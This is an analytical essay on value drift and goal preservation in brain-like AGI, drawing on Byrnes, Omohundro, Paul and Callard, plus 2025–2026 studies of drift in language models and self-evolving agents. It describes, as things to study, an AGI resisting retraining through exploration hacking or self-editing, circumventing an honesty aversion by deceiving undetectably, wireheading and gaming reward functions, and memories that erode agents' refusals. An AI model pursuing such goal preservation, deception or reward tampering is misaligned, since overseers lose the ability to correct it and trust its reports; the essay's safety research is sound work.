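### Can reasoning create a new concern?

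In the 2025 discussion under *Perils*, the commenter who traced utilitarian feelings to repeated exposure argued that innate drives explain less of morality than Byrnes thinks. The commenter said that people learn much of their morality from culture, and that culture has sources besides social instinct, since even selfish agents can benefit from cooperating. The commenter also called utilitarian ideas "profoundly unnatural" to human social instincts.

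Byrnes thought this overstated the gap, because every movement or ideology draws on something people already find motivating, such as compassion, justice, spite, righteous indignation, curiosity or power over others. In his view, effective altruism draws mostly on compassion, while xenophobia draws on a different innate drive. No movement campaigns about whether trees have an even or an odd number of leaves. He added that indifference needs no explanation, because a learning agent is indifferent to anything that has never been connected to its rewards.

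He also disputed the commenter's account of how people absorb culture. A language model learns it by predicting text, but in his view people absorb it because their innate drives make them want to, and they especially copy people they see as high-status. Someone could understand a hundred pages of utilitarian philosophy perfectly without caring about strangers, and is more likely to start caring if they admire the author.

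Much of this disagreement arises because Byrnes asks where the motivation comes from, while the commenter asks how people decide what to apply it to. Compassion may supply all the motivation for a utilitarian's concern for people she will never meet, but compassion alone did not lead most of her ancestors to that concern. Reasoning could have extended her compassion to those people without adding any motivation of its own. Byrnes accepts that innate drives push in different directions, and that where a person ends up is complicated and "perhaps underdetermined".

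The example of the leaves is also weaker than it first appears. Suppose a charismatic teacher persuaded her followers that an even number of leaves was a sign of purity. They might count leaves for hours, admire accurate counters and despise careless ones. People already become passionate about the colour of a football shirt or a misprinted stamp. If approval is an innate drive, as Byrnes proposes, it can attach to almost anything an admired person values. The absence of such a movement therefore shows only that people need some motive to care about leaves, not that human nature rules it out.

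### How far a reward function limits drift

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would like to know from its reward function which values it could never acquire. One reader of *Perils* illustrated why this would be difficult with an agent that gets a reward whenever somebody is stabbed, and an overseer who stabs someone each time the agent solves a sudoku. The agent would learn to look forward to solving sudokus. A programmer who had seen only the reward function would have predicted an interest in violence but not in sudokus.

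Byrnes agreed that an agent's goals depend on its environment as well as its reward function, but he argued that no environment can make up for a bad enough reward function. If the overseer stopped rewarding sudokus, the agent's liking for them should fade, like the mouse's interest in the smell of cheese. But if the agent never did another sudoku, it could go on liking them, just as Allport's banker went on loving the sea.

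A reader hoped that most people would reach similar moral judgements after very long reflection, because their innate rewards are mostly the same, but put the probability at only 0.7. People might reach very different judgements because they started with different desires, or because they disagreed about how much to consult their innate reactions while reflecting. Two AGIs with identical reward functions could also diverge in this way if their early experiences differed.

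The human cases suggest that how far values can drift also depends on the kind of reward. Hunger comes back every day and food satisfies it in an obvious way, so people rarely develop lasting values that prevent them from eating. Compassion allows more variation, because a person has to decide who is suffering, but it still concerns how somebody feels. Approval allows the most, since it can reward nearly anything the right people admire. The values of an AGI with a drive for approval could therefore change a lot without any change to its reward function. Adding a well-built drive for compassion would not rule this out, because the two drives could conflict. The strikers in the Maze, for example, still had a drive to eat, but other drives were stronger at the time.

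## Whether an agent would protect its values or let them change

A reward function leaves an AGI's values a lot of room to change, but an AGI that could foresee a change might try to prevent it. Many AI safety researchers think a capable agent usually would, because it has goals and can plan.

### Gandhi and the pill

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he knows what it does. He doesn't want people to die, and he expects that after taking the pill he would kill some of them, so he refuses it. The example comes from Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, a page that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2016. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, had already argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals. The argument has four steps:

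1. The agent chooses the action that it expects to have the best consequences, judged by the goals it has now.
2. It understands that its future actions will depend on its future goals.
3. It therefore expects that if its goals changed, it would achieve less of what it wants now.
4. So, other things being equal, it avoids anything that it expects to change its goals.

The goal doesn't have to be a good one. An agent that wanted only to make paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about people, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

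Yudkowsky separates wanting stable goals from having them. The first two steps are enough to make an agent want stability, but to achieve it the agent must also know which events would change its goals. Gandhi can easily protect his goals because the pill works at once and he knows its effect. A woman who listens to a friend's argument about pig farming doesn't know beforehand that it may lead her to give up bacon. A brain-like AGI could change its values slightly by thinking, and to avoid this it would have to predict where a line of thought would lead before following it.

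In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk based on his paper, Omohundro describes three exceptions in which an agent would change its own goal. First, the goal could be about how the goal itself is stored, for instance that the stored number should be zero, so that the agent could achieve it only by changing what is stored. Second, the agent could save storage by deleting parts of a very long goal that it never expected to use. Third, it could give itself a desire for revenge even to its own detriment, and let its opponents see this to deter them from attacking. Omohundro considers the first two unlikely in practice. In the third, the agent adopts a new goal because it serves the old ones. Even Gandhi might take a pill that made him vengeful if he were sure that the threat would prevent a war and that he would never have to carry it out.

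The argument applies to an agent's present desires, which may differ from its reward function. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants high reward. It would protect that desire but rewrite the reward function to give infinite reward. He also considers whether developers could get an AGI used to change by altering its reward function many times in training. He sees no reason this would work, because at any moment the AGI would have some desires and plan according to them.

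Byrnes tentatively thinks an agent with two goals would keep both, even though deleting one would let it give all its time to the other. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between goals X and Y, and rates the result as log X + log Y, where X and Y are the hours it gives to each. Each extra hour on a goal then adds less than the one before. With natural logarithms, five hours on each gives a total of 3.2, nine hours on X and one on Y gives 2.2, and ten hours on X gives minus infinity. If the agent deleted its desire for Y, it would spend all ten hours on X, which is the worst result by its present standards. If it combined the goals differently, such as by simple addition, it might have no objection to dropping one.

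### Projects that take years

Goal preservation matters most to an agent that wants something in the distant future. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the example of a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is partway through a disarmament project that will take years. He refuses a psychedelic drug or meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is, because if he accepted, he would stop working on the project and it would probably fail.

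An agent has more reason to protect a goal the longer the goal needs its effort. The workshop would have been no threat if he had only wanted a pleasant weekend, and it would be much less of a threat to the project in its final week, when his colleagues could finish without him. Similarly, someone who dislikes loud music and only wants to avoid it now has little reason to mind if he comes to like it next year.

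Byrnes thinks an AGI would have to care about the future to be effective enough to count as an AGI. He therefore regards goal preservation as "a very strong default" but not inevitable, because an agent may have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek a change in its values. His evidence is that people accept and seek such changes in themselves.

### Older and wiser

People are often suspicious of changes in values, and use words like "brainwashing" and "indoctrination" for them. Byrnes mentions radical teenagers who tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative. But people are also often glad of how their values have changed over the decades, and say they have grown wiser. Byrnes acknowledges the cynical explanation that they had no choice and are making the best of it. A person looking back at fifty also judges the change by her values at fifty, so her approval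 is weak evidence that she would have agreed to it at twenty. She probably would not have foreseen it either, if people expect as little future change as research on the end of history illusion suggests.

Still, many people accept in advance that they will change. Byrnes argues that this is because people's wishes about their own desires mostly follow the approval of those they admire. A person will want to keep an open mind or stay loyal to a cause depending on which of these the people she admires look up to. An agent without Approval Reward, he argues, wants to want something only as a means of getting it. If it wants to cure cancer, it wants to go on wanting that until it has succeeded.

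Byrnes adds two qualifications. Approval Reward can mildly lock in a person's desires, because her values influence whom she admires, and those people then influence her values. It can also give her an ordinary long-term goal, such as impressing a particular person next year, which she would have reason to protect like any other goal.

One reader of the essay, who had been "pathologically selfless", described changing their values on purpose by replacing the imagined observer whose approval they sought with a fictional character. They soon began to feel proud of things they did for their own benefit, which had almost never happened before. They also reported that the deaths of loved ones had hardly affected them since. They called the result "a mess", though not a failure. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that an agent with Approval Reward could change its own values considerably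 by choosing whose approval to imagine.

People may also welcome a change because they think it reveals what they valued all along. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* proposes that people treat reward as evidence about their own values. Someone who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae, and enjoys them concludes that they are good, much as she would update any other belief. An agent unsure of its values in this way would have a reason to seek new experiences and learn from them. But the proposal needs some way to distinguish rewards that reveal values from rewards that corrupt them, since a first cigarette may also be rewarding, and few people would conclude that they had always valued smoking.

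A commenter on *Perils* offers a less encouraging explanation of people's openness to value change. The commenter argues that ordinary people do not optimise hard enough to think of preserving their goals as a way to achieve them, so their behaviour is weak evidence about an AGI more intelligent than any person. The commenter adds that researchers at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried and failed to find a stable set of motives that would not give an agent an incentive to preserve its goals.

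People do sometimes think of the strategy, though. A novice who enters a monastery arranges her life so that it will be hard to stop wanting what she wants now, and the radical teenagers have at least understood the problem. The commenter's point is more convincing as a claim that people rarely use the strategy and put little effort into it. If that explains why humans are open to value change, people who plan further ahead should guard their values more closely. If Byrnes is right, how closely people guard their values should depend more on whose approval they care about, and people with little Approval Reward should be especially protective of their long-term goals. He thinks many sociopaths lack it, so researchers could in principle compare them with other people who plan equally far ahead. So far, both explanations rest on everyday examples.

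### The smelly passage

The same commenter thinks many human values would not lead even a very intelligent agent to protect them. Suppose a man's fastest walk to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. He dislikes the smell when he is there or vividly imagines being there. Then he thinks of wearing a mask that filters the air. His aversion doesn't put him off this plan, because the plan doesn't involve smelling anything bad.

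The commenter contrasts this momentary aversion with a preference over whole histories of the world, which would count every walk through a smelly passage as bad whether or not the man noticed the smell. To use invented numbers, suppose he walks to work 200 times a year, the shortcut is worth 0.5 to him each time, and smelling the passage is worth −1. With only the momentary aversion, he goes the long way unless he has a mask, which lets him take the shortcut and gain 100 a year. With the whole-history preference, each walk through the passage counts as −1 even with the mask on, so the shortcut would give him 100 − 200 = −100 a year and he still goes the long way.

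Suppose he is offered a pill that would remove the aversion or the preference. If he has only the momentary aversion, he should take the pill, because he could then use the shortcut in comfort. He is in Gandhi's position only if he has the whole-history preference. He should then refuse, because the pill would lead him to start using the shortcut, and he now regards each of those 200 walks as bad.

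An AGI's honesty could be of either kind. Developers might train it until the thought of misleading someone was unpleasant to it. The commenter expects that the AGI, in pursuing its long-term goals, would then treat this aversion as an obstacle and look for a plan that did not trigger it, perhaps one that misled people in a way the AGI did not classify as misleading. The AGI might also put itself through something like exposure therapy until the aversion faded. Omohundro described a similar problem in his talk. A system designed to feel revulsion at the idea of changing its own code might build another agent to run the changed code instead.

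Byrnes replied that an agent can dislike something both in itself and for its consequences. A runner may want to avoid stubbing her toe because it would spoil her marathon and because it hurts. The commenter agreed that an aversion to misleading people could be useful, especially if the AGI's task was not too hard and the first workable plan it found happened to be honest, but argued that the aversion would not be reliable because strong long-term goals would keep pushing against it.

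In people, pride may partly protect values from change. A woman who dislikes lying may also be proud of being honest, so she would feel ashamed at the idea of training herself to lie comfortably. On Byrnes's account, this shame would be a momentary reaction, like her dislike of lying, but it would be directed at the plan to remove her honesty. So a value could have some protection without being a preference over whole histories. The protection would be limited, since she might avoid the shame by describing the plan in a flattering way, such as learning to be tactful.

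### Avoiding the first cigarette

Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Not smoking keeps him from getting the reward that would raise the value his brain assigns to smoking. He calls this kind of avoidance "deliberate incomplete exploration". In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying new actions and getting into new situations. An agent avoids a situation in this way when it expects the situation to be rewarding and expects the reward to change its desires in a way it doesn't want.

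Avoiding influences that might change one's values works well for cigarettes, which are easy to recognise and to do without. It would be harder with moral arguments or new friends. An AGI that refused to read anything that might change its values would miss much information about the world, and so be worse at pursuing the values it was protecting.

An AGI might have more direct methods, which people lack because brain surgery is much harder than editing code. It could break into its own system and lower the learning rate α for some or all of its desires, perhaps to zero. It could also build a successor whose desires updated differently, or give itself a way to pause each update, inspect it, and reverse it if it disliked the result. This last method would let it undo some changes it had not foreseen.

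Whether this is good for the developers depends on the values the AGI is protecting. If it already cares about people in the way they intended, it might avoid experiences that would corrupt it, as a recovering alcoholic avoids bars. If it has learned to care mainly about looking helpful, it might use the same methods to avoid the training that would have corrected it. The AGI would regard avoiding these experiences as an improvement in both cases. Researchers often call the second case "exploration hacking", a term Byrnes attributes to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Byrnes finds the term misleading for the general strategy because it suggests the strategy is always harmful.

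The result would also depend on when the agent began to protect its values. It cannot do this until it understands itself well enough to see threats to them, and by then it will already have learned many of them. Byrnes points out that the values it locked in could depend on which ones it acquired first, and perhaps even on the random seed used in training. Goal preservation could therefore stop drift at an arbitrary point. If developers planned to teach an AGI to be diligent in March and considerate in June, but it learned to protect its values in April, it might stay diligent and never become considerate.

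### Choosing to become someone else

Gandhi knows exactly what the pill would do and how bad that would be. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people often have to make major choices without such knowledge. Her best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all say that they love their new lives, but that you can't understand what it is like until you are one. The change would give you experiences you can't now imagine and alter what you care about. Paul thinks that having a first child can be like this. She concludes that you can't make such a choice rationally by estimating how much you would value the result, but that you can make it by asking whether you want to discover what that life would be like.

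A woman could ask other parents or read surveys of their wellbeing, but Paul replies that such general evidence doesn't tell her what the experience would be worth to her. The parents also answer using values they acquired after having children. The same problem affects the vampires' enthusiasm, and it would affect the answers if Gandhi asked people who had taken the pill whether they regretted it.

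In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks which values should guide a choice that may change them. A man's present values may favour remaining childless, while the values he would have as a father would favour having the child. In his book on the subject, Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to the values of a person's past, present and future selves. An agent that did this would be less protective of its present goals. But if future values count whatever they are, Gandhi would have to give some weight to how satisfied he would be as a murderer.

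On Paul's view, an AGI's approval of a transformative change to itself could never be fully informed. Developers could let a copy of the AGI go through the change and report back, but its report would reflect its new values. This problem is less serious if the AGI's values concern events in the outside world. Gandhi does not need to know what it would feel like to want to kill, because he can predict that people would die. An AGI that cared about human survival could judge a change by predicting what it would do afterwards. It would have more difficulty judging a change in its idea of what makes a life good, because its present idea is the only standard it has.

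The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, asks how a person can deliberately acquire a value she doesn't yet have. Approving of the value isn't enough, because she can judge it only by her existing values. She may conclude from them that she ought to care about music and still not care about it. Callard then adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from the old ones, as when someone who values her health learns to like the gym, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't follow, it came to her by luck or from outside, and she did not create it.

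Callard's answer is aspiration. A woman who suspects she is missing something in opera might take a class, listen to the same recording many times, and copy how a friend who loves it listens. She can't say exactly what she is looking for, and at first she may pretend to enjoy it more than she does. In Callard's view, the standard for her efforts comes from the person she is trying to become, whom she gradually understands better. Callard compares this to rebuilding a boat at sea. The sailors have to stand on the old planks while they work, but they could still turn a rowboat into a much larger ship. Teachers and friends matter because they already care about what she is trying to care about.

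This suggests that developers would learn little by asking an AGI for a single approval before a change. An AGI that judged every proposal by its present values would approve changes that followed from them and reject anything really new, including changes its developers would welcome. If it deferred to the agent it was trying to become, it might approve almost anything, since an agent that had drifted badly would probably endorse its own values too. Callard avoids this difficulty partly by treating aspiration as learning, which assumes there is something valuable to learn. A cult recruit may also work hard, admire his teachers and feel that he is gradually coming to understand. To tell him apart from the woman learning to love opera, an observer would have to judge the worth of what he is learning to care about.

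## What differs in a machine, and what current AI systems show

The woman learning to love opera has a friend to copy, years to learn, and much the same innate drives as the rest of the audience. A brain-like AGI might have none of these. Byrnes warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that human social instincts have always worked with a human body, a human culture and human speed, so the same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine.

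### From a person to a machine

The largest difference is probably that programmers choose the AGI's reward function. If they leave out social drives, as Byrnes expects by default, the AGI's values won't follow fashion, because it won't find admiration rewarding. But nothing will keep its idea of kindness close to other people's either. Leaving out these drives would therefore speed up drift less than it would redirect it towards whatever the programmers did reward.

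Including only some of the human drives could be just as bad. Byrnes expects that an AGI with a strong Sympathy Reward and nothing to balance it would maximise pleasure ruthlessly, for example by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. He thinks Approval Reward counters this in people by making them proud of respecting what others want. He argues that Sympathy Reward should work at some range of strengths between having no effect and overriding every other motive, but he doesn't know where that range lies.

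Faster thought would speed up any drift that comes from thinking, and it would also mean more thinking for each outside experience. An AGI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person and met its supervisor once a week would have the equivalent of almost two years alone between meetings. In the bacon example, a hundred rehearsals for every enjoyable breakfast would keep the score for bacon between 2.6 and 3.5, well below its range with one rehearsal per breakfast. An AGI's values would similarly depend more on its own trains of thought, unless outside rewards also reached it faster, as they might if it worked mostly with software.

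Copies of an AGI would start with identical values, which no two people do. Copies that worked separately would gradually diverge, and might then notice one another's mistakes. If developers instead combined what all the copies had learned, a change in one copy's values could spread to the rest without persuasion. Copying could therefore speed up the group's drift or slow it down, depending on how much of their learning the copies shared.

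When a person develops strange new opinions, friends who can follow her reasoning usually tell her so. An AGI much more capable than people might have no such friends, and might treat human objections as a parent treats a young child's. Without this correction, the steps of drift would add up, even though each would be no bigger. In the earlier set-point model, cutting the pull k from 0.5 to 0.05 a year would raise the eventual spread from 1.0 to about 3.2.

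An AGI that can edit itself might use that ability to preserve its goals and stop value drift almost entirely. But a misjudged edit could also change its values more in an afternoon than a person's values change in decades.

### Decency without the risk of getting caught

Great power would remove many of the penalties that help keep people decent. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether an AGI's honesty and helpfulness would survive without those penalties. He presents the question as a dialogue between his pessimistic and optimistic sides.

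The pessimist starts from the theory that people mostly act to gain prestige. A superintelligence with that motive would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. The pessimist also argues that Byrnes's own honesty depends on the possibility of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself being found out and feeling ashamed. A sufficiently capable AGI could devise lies that nobody would detect, so nothing would stop it from lying. On this view, the desire for approval keeps people honest only while they have comparable power and can shame one another.

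The optimist replies that this misdescribes Byrnes's motive. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he hardly minds annoying someone by disagreeing in public, as long as he is confident that he's right. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreement should bother him more. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is proud of being honest and correct, and dreads failing at that even in private. This matters because fear of detection is not a form of niceness, and a ruthless AGI that feared detection would wait until it had a really good plan.

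The pessimist then warns that isolation and unchecked power make people behave badly. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. If human pride does depend on contact with people who might disapprove, programmers might be able to find the mechanism responsible and adjust it. Byrnes is closer to the optimist's view, provided the AGI has the right kind of motives.

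Neither side has much evidence. Lee still faced elections, colleagues and foreign governments. Byrnes's pride may have grown out of thousands of occasions when somebody could have caught him, even if he no longer thinks about being caught. The TD rule suggests that an AGI could lose such pride if it expected to feel ashamed after a lie and then felt nothing, because each undetected lie would weaken the expectation. With the α of 0.2 from the bacon example, about 11 per cent of the expectation would remain after ten lies. But an AGI that was too proud to tell the first lie would never discover that it felt no shame, so its honesty could last for a very long time and still be fragile.

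In a second exchange, the pessimist imagines an AGI that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to follow their norms. Over the years it could satisfy both by nudging the norms towards accepting the heroin drips, without deciding to. The optimist answers that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant AGI with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. Byrnes considers this failure possible but not inevitable. The optimist's answer assumes that the AGI's own standards would not shift along with everyone else's, since otherwise it would see nothing wrong with its conduct.

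### Why language models are indirect evidence

Nobody can test these arguments on a brain-like AGI yet, but researchers have measured several kinds of drift in large language models. These models acquire most of their dispositions by imitating people. As Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Static Models*, developers usually train a model first to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and finally adjust it to human preferences. The finished model has nothing like hunger or sympathy that keeps rewarding it.

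Most models also keep the same weights until the provider's next central update, which comes every few weeks or months according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Between updates, a model's behaviour can change because of its context, the text it is currently working from. This effect ends when the text is deleted, whereas a change in the weights remains. The difference is roughly like that between a person being irritable after reading an upsetting article and having become bitter over ten years.

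### Changes that come from the context

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. In one set of tasks, pairs of models discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. Sometimes they debated freely, and sometimes one spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other with a particular technique, such as giving relevant facts or appealing to empathy. In another set, six models answered 51 political questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, or doing their own research online.

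The researchers also measured behaviour, by giving the models tasks in which their choice of action or use of a software tool implied an opinion. For example, a model whose answers support veganism may or may not pick a vegan restaurant. The table gives some of the results.

| Share of responses that changed | Stated opinion | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, after debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, after persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% |
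| Claude Sonnet 4, after debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after persuasion with facts | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Grok 4, after reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, after research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

GPT-5's stated opinions changed more than its behaviour in the discussions, while Claude's changed less. During persuasion, stated opinions shifted within the first few rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. Someone who only asked a model for its opinions could therefore miss much of the change in its behaviour.

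These figures probably exaggerate how easily a typical opinion shifts, because the researchers selected safety requests on which the two models disagreed, and a nearly undecided model can switch sides after a small push. Still, GPT-5's agreement moved an average of 29 points during debate on a scale from 0 to 100, which is a lot. The researchers repeated their questions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the changes would last in a longer conversation.

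The reading experiments also suggest that models respond to more than the arguments about the question. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, and this had no consistent effect on how much opinions shifted. The general slant of a text may have been enough to shift them, much as a documentary about pigs can change what someone thinks of when she sees bacon.

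Newer models seem better at resisting direct pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund, told them to maximise profit, and sent them messages in favour of cutting emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal, but the others showed practically no drift in 30 steps. The researchers then had these models continue from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

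A model's own past could have the same effect. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its instructions to favour low emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, but the model usually succeeded when it reasoned at length before answering.

This is some evidence about how copies of an AGI might influence one another. A copy that resisted every argument for a new goal might still adopt it by taking over work from a copy that had already drifted. But these models got their goals from instructions, and unclear wording explained some of the failures, so a model that followed the wrong instruction had not necessarily lost a value of its own.

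### Memories that an agent keeps

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that only save information for later sessions from "self-evolving" agents, which update their own memory, rules or skills as they work.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories of harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. The models' weights never changed, but every model then carried out more harmful requests than before. The researchers suspected longer prompts might be the cause, so they also tested five of the models with extra instructions of the same length in place of the memories.

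| Harmful web requests carried out | Before | With memories | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The memories recorded how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them, which made the agents more likely to act. In the household tests, harmful behaviour rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting point. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. When the researchers added memories of refusing harmful tasks, the agents became safer but also refused some harmless requests.

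*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or skills. The tests used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with 48 sequences of ordinary tasks followed by safety tests. In all but one comparison, the assistants that had revised themselves completed more of the later tasks. However, they also failed safety tests that unrevised versions passed, for instance by disclosing access information that the recipient didn't need. The researchers searched for task sequences that would produce such failures, so the results show that the failures can happen but not how common they are.

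An agent can also learn the wrong lesson about what people want. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave models invented memories for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, several leading models chose actions that had succeeded before but went against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent only reassured a gunshot victim and suggested deep breathing. Byrnes expects similar behaviour from an AGI that wants Hugh's approval. However, the researchers designed the memories to elicit these choices, and the models' weights did not change.

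### Changes in the weights

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four small models through the training stages that come after learning to imitate text. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They defined a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance, so they measured something close to stated judgements.

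Fine-tuning on example answers set most of these stances, often very early. Training one model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, almost entirely within the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, made it more supportive of immigration instead. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, whereas 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The models acquired these stances from examples collected mainly to teach them to follow instructions.

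Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people or another AI system preferred, usually changed these stances very little. In the two popular datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values and differed mostly in style, such as length or tone. A model could therefore learn the preferred style without learning a different stance on immigration. There were exceptions, including one method that raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27.

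To test this explanation, the researchers created pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation changed the models' stances considerably, especially in directions they already favoured. Training with proximal policy optimisation still hardly changed them, because this method penalises a model for departing from its earlier behaviour. A smaller penalty allowed more drift. The models' stability therefore came partly from uninformative training examples and partly from a penalty that developers had built in. It does not show that values set early are hard to change later, just as stable answers from adults may only show that their circumstances have stayed the same.

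Bhatia and colleagues chose what their models learned from, but some systems generate their own training material. Shao and colleagues studied one in which a model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Over 200 steps of this training, the models gave gradually fewer safe responses to harmful requests. After training itself to use a computer, another agent began to obey harmful instructions it used to refuse. On Byrnes's account, a learned habit should fade like this if nothing continues to reward it, but the agents might equally have become worse at recognising danger.

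Saved memories had a large effect in the same study, without any change to the weights. After an agent had summarised its experience of programming tasks three times, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99 to 54 per cent. Its developers could have reversed this by deleting the summaries, but to reverse the self-training they would have needed a copy of the earlier weights or further training.

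The part of a model that keeps learning may affect whether changes in its weights accumulate. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares ways of teaching a language model seven tasks in succession. With LoRA, which trains small additions to the network, the model's internal representations of general mathematics and code kept moving further from the original. When the model stored new knowledge in a separate lookup table, these representations shifted by about 25 per cent after the first task and then stayed there. The first pattern resembles a random walk and the second a set-point model, but a model's values might behave differently from its representations of mathematics and code.

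Reinforcement learning during use would be closer to Byrnes's design. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports that it was the most effective way for language models to take in new knowledge but was sensitive to noisy rewards. An AGI that learned this way might pick up values from accidental rewards as well as intended ones.

### What would be closer evidence

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, projects that drift could cut the success rate of groups of AI agents from 87 to 51 per cent. The figures come from simulated workflows and depend on how he modelled them, so they are a poor substitute for measurements.

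Researchers are beginning to test real agents over longer periods. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through simulated weeks of replayed news, market data and social media, but measured their performance, not their values. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) proposes judging continual learning partly by whether an agent keeps its goal over long, open-ended tasks. This would be closer to a test of value drift, especially if the agent had learned the goal rather than read it in its instructions.

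Researchers would learn the most by following a model-based reinforcement learner with explicit drives through a long life. It could be a simulated creature with one drive for food and another for a companion's welfare. Researchers could make 50 copies after its early training, keep the reward function fixed, and give half of the copies more time to plan between actions. At intervals, they would clear each copy's short-term memory and then measure how much food it gave up to help its companion. Clearing the memory would let them test what the copy had learned rather than what it had just been thinking about.

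If thinking alone can move values, the copies that planned more should change more, even with the same experiences. If reward pulls values back, the copies' values should eventually stop growing further apart. The researchers could also separate some copies from their companions for a long time, or give them complete power over their companions, to test the pessimist's claim that decency needs occasional correction. These experiments could test the effects of rehearsal, isolation and power long before anyone could test those of a moral argument, which the creature couldn't follow because it would have no concept of justice or honesty.

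## Anticipating and limiting drift

Experiments on simulated creatures might show how quickly values drift, but developers would still have to decide how much drift to allow. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two dilemmas that he has repeatedly thought through without resolving.

He calls one of them the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Suppose a system labels an AGI's actions as honest or dishonest, and the AGI learns from the labels which plans feel good. If it keeps learning from new labels, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels are wrong, and the AGI will learn to earn the "honest" label whether or not it is being honest. This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once somebody aims at it. If the AGI stops learning from the labels, its concepts will still change, and the reactions it learned earlier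 will no longer mean what they used to.

In the value drift dilemma, developers can't predict what an AGI will want later if they lock in none of its values. But locking in some values, for example that torture is bad, prevents moral growth and makes the AGI brittle, so it may break when technology and understanding change radically.

For a long time Byrnes would reject a plan because of one side of a dilemma, switch to another plan, and reject that one because of the other side. He began to feel that no solution could exist. He now considers this a mistake, because humanity would face both dilemmas even if AGI were impossible. If forced to choose, he would mostly let the updates continue rather than lock values in. People already live this way, and he thinks an AGI could use its own foresight to preserve the values important to it.

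The comparison with people is only partly reassuring, because human drives have flaws too. A taste for sweetness presumably helped our ancestors find ripe fruit, but it now increases demand for soft drinks. When he is pessimistic, Byrnes suspects that humanity would also end up maximising pleasure if it had long enough. But no single person has had the power to take an innate drive to its extreme, and an AGI might have that power.

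Byrnes also thinks it is very hard to write a reward function without such flaws. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he challenges readers to write one that would make an AI support human wellbeing, and offers to explain how the AI would game it. If the AI were rewarded for signs of happiness, for instance, it could alter people so that they show more of them. It could also tamper with the reward signal directly, which is known as wireheading. He compares the learning algorithm to a river flowing to the sea, and says that developers who block one route should expect it to find another.

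### Stopping the updates

The simplest remedy for specification gaming is to set the learning rate α for desires to zero after a certain time, while the AGI keeps learning facts. Byrnes thinks the AGI could remain very capable because it could still plan with foresight, although it might have more trouble forming new habits.

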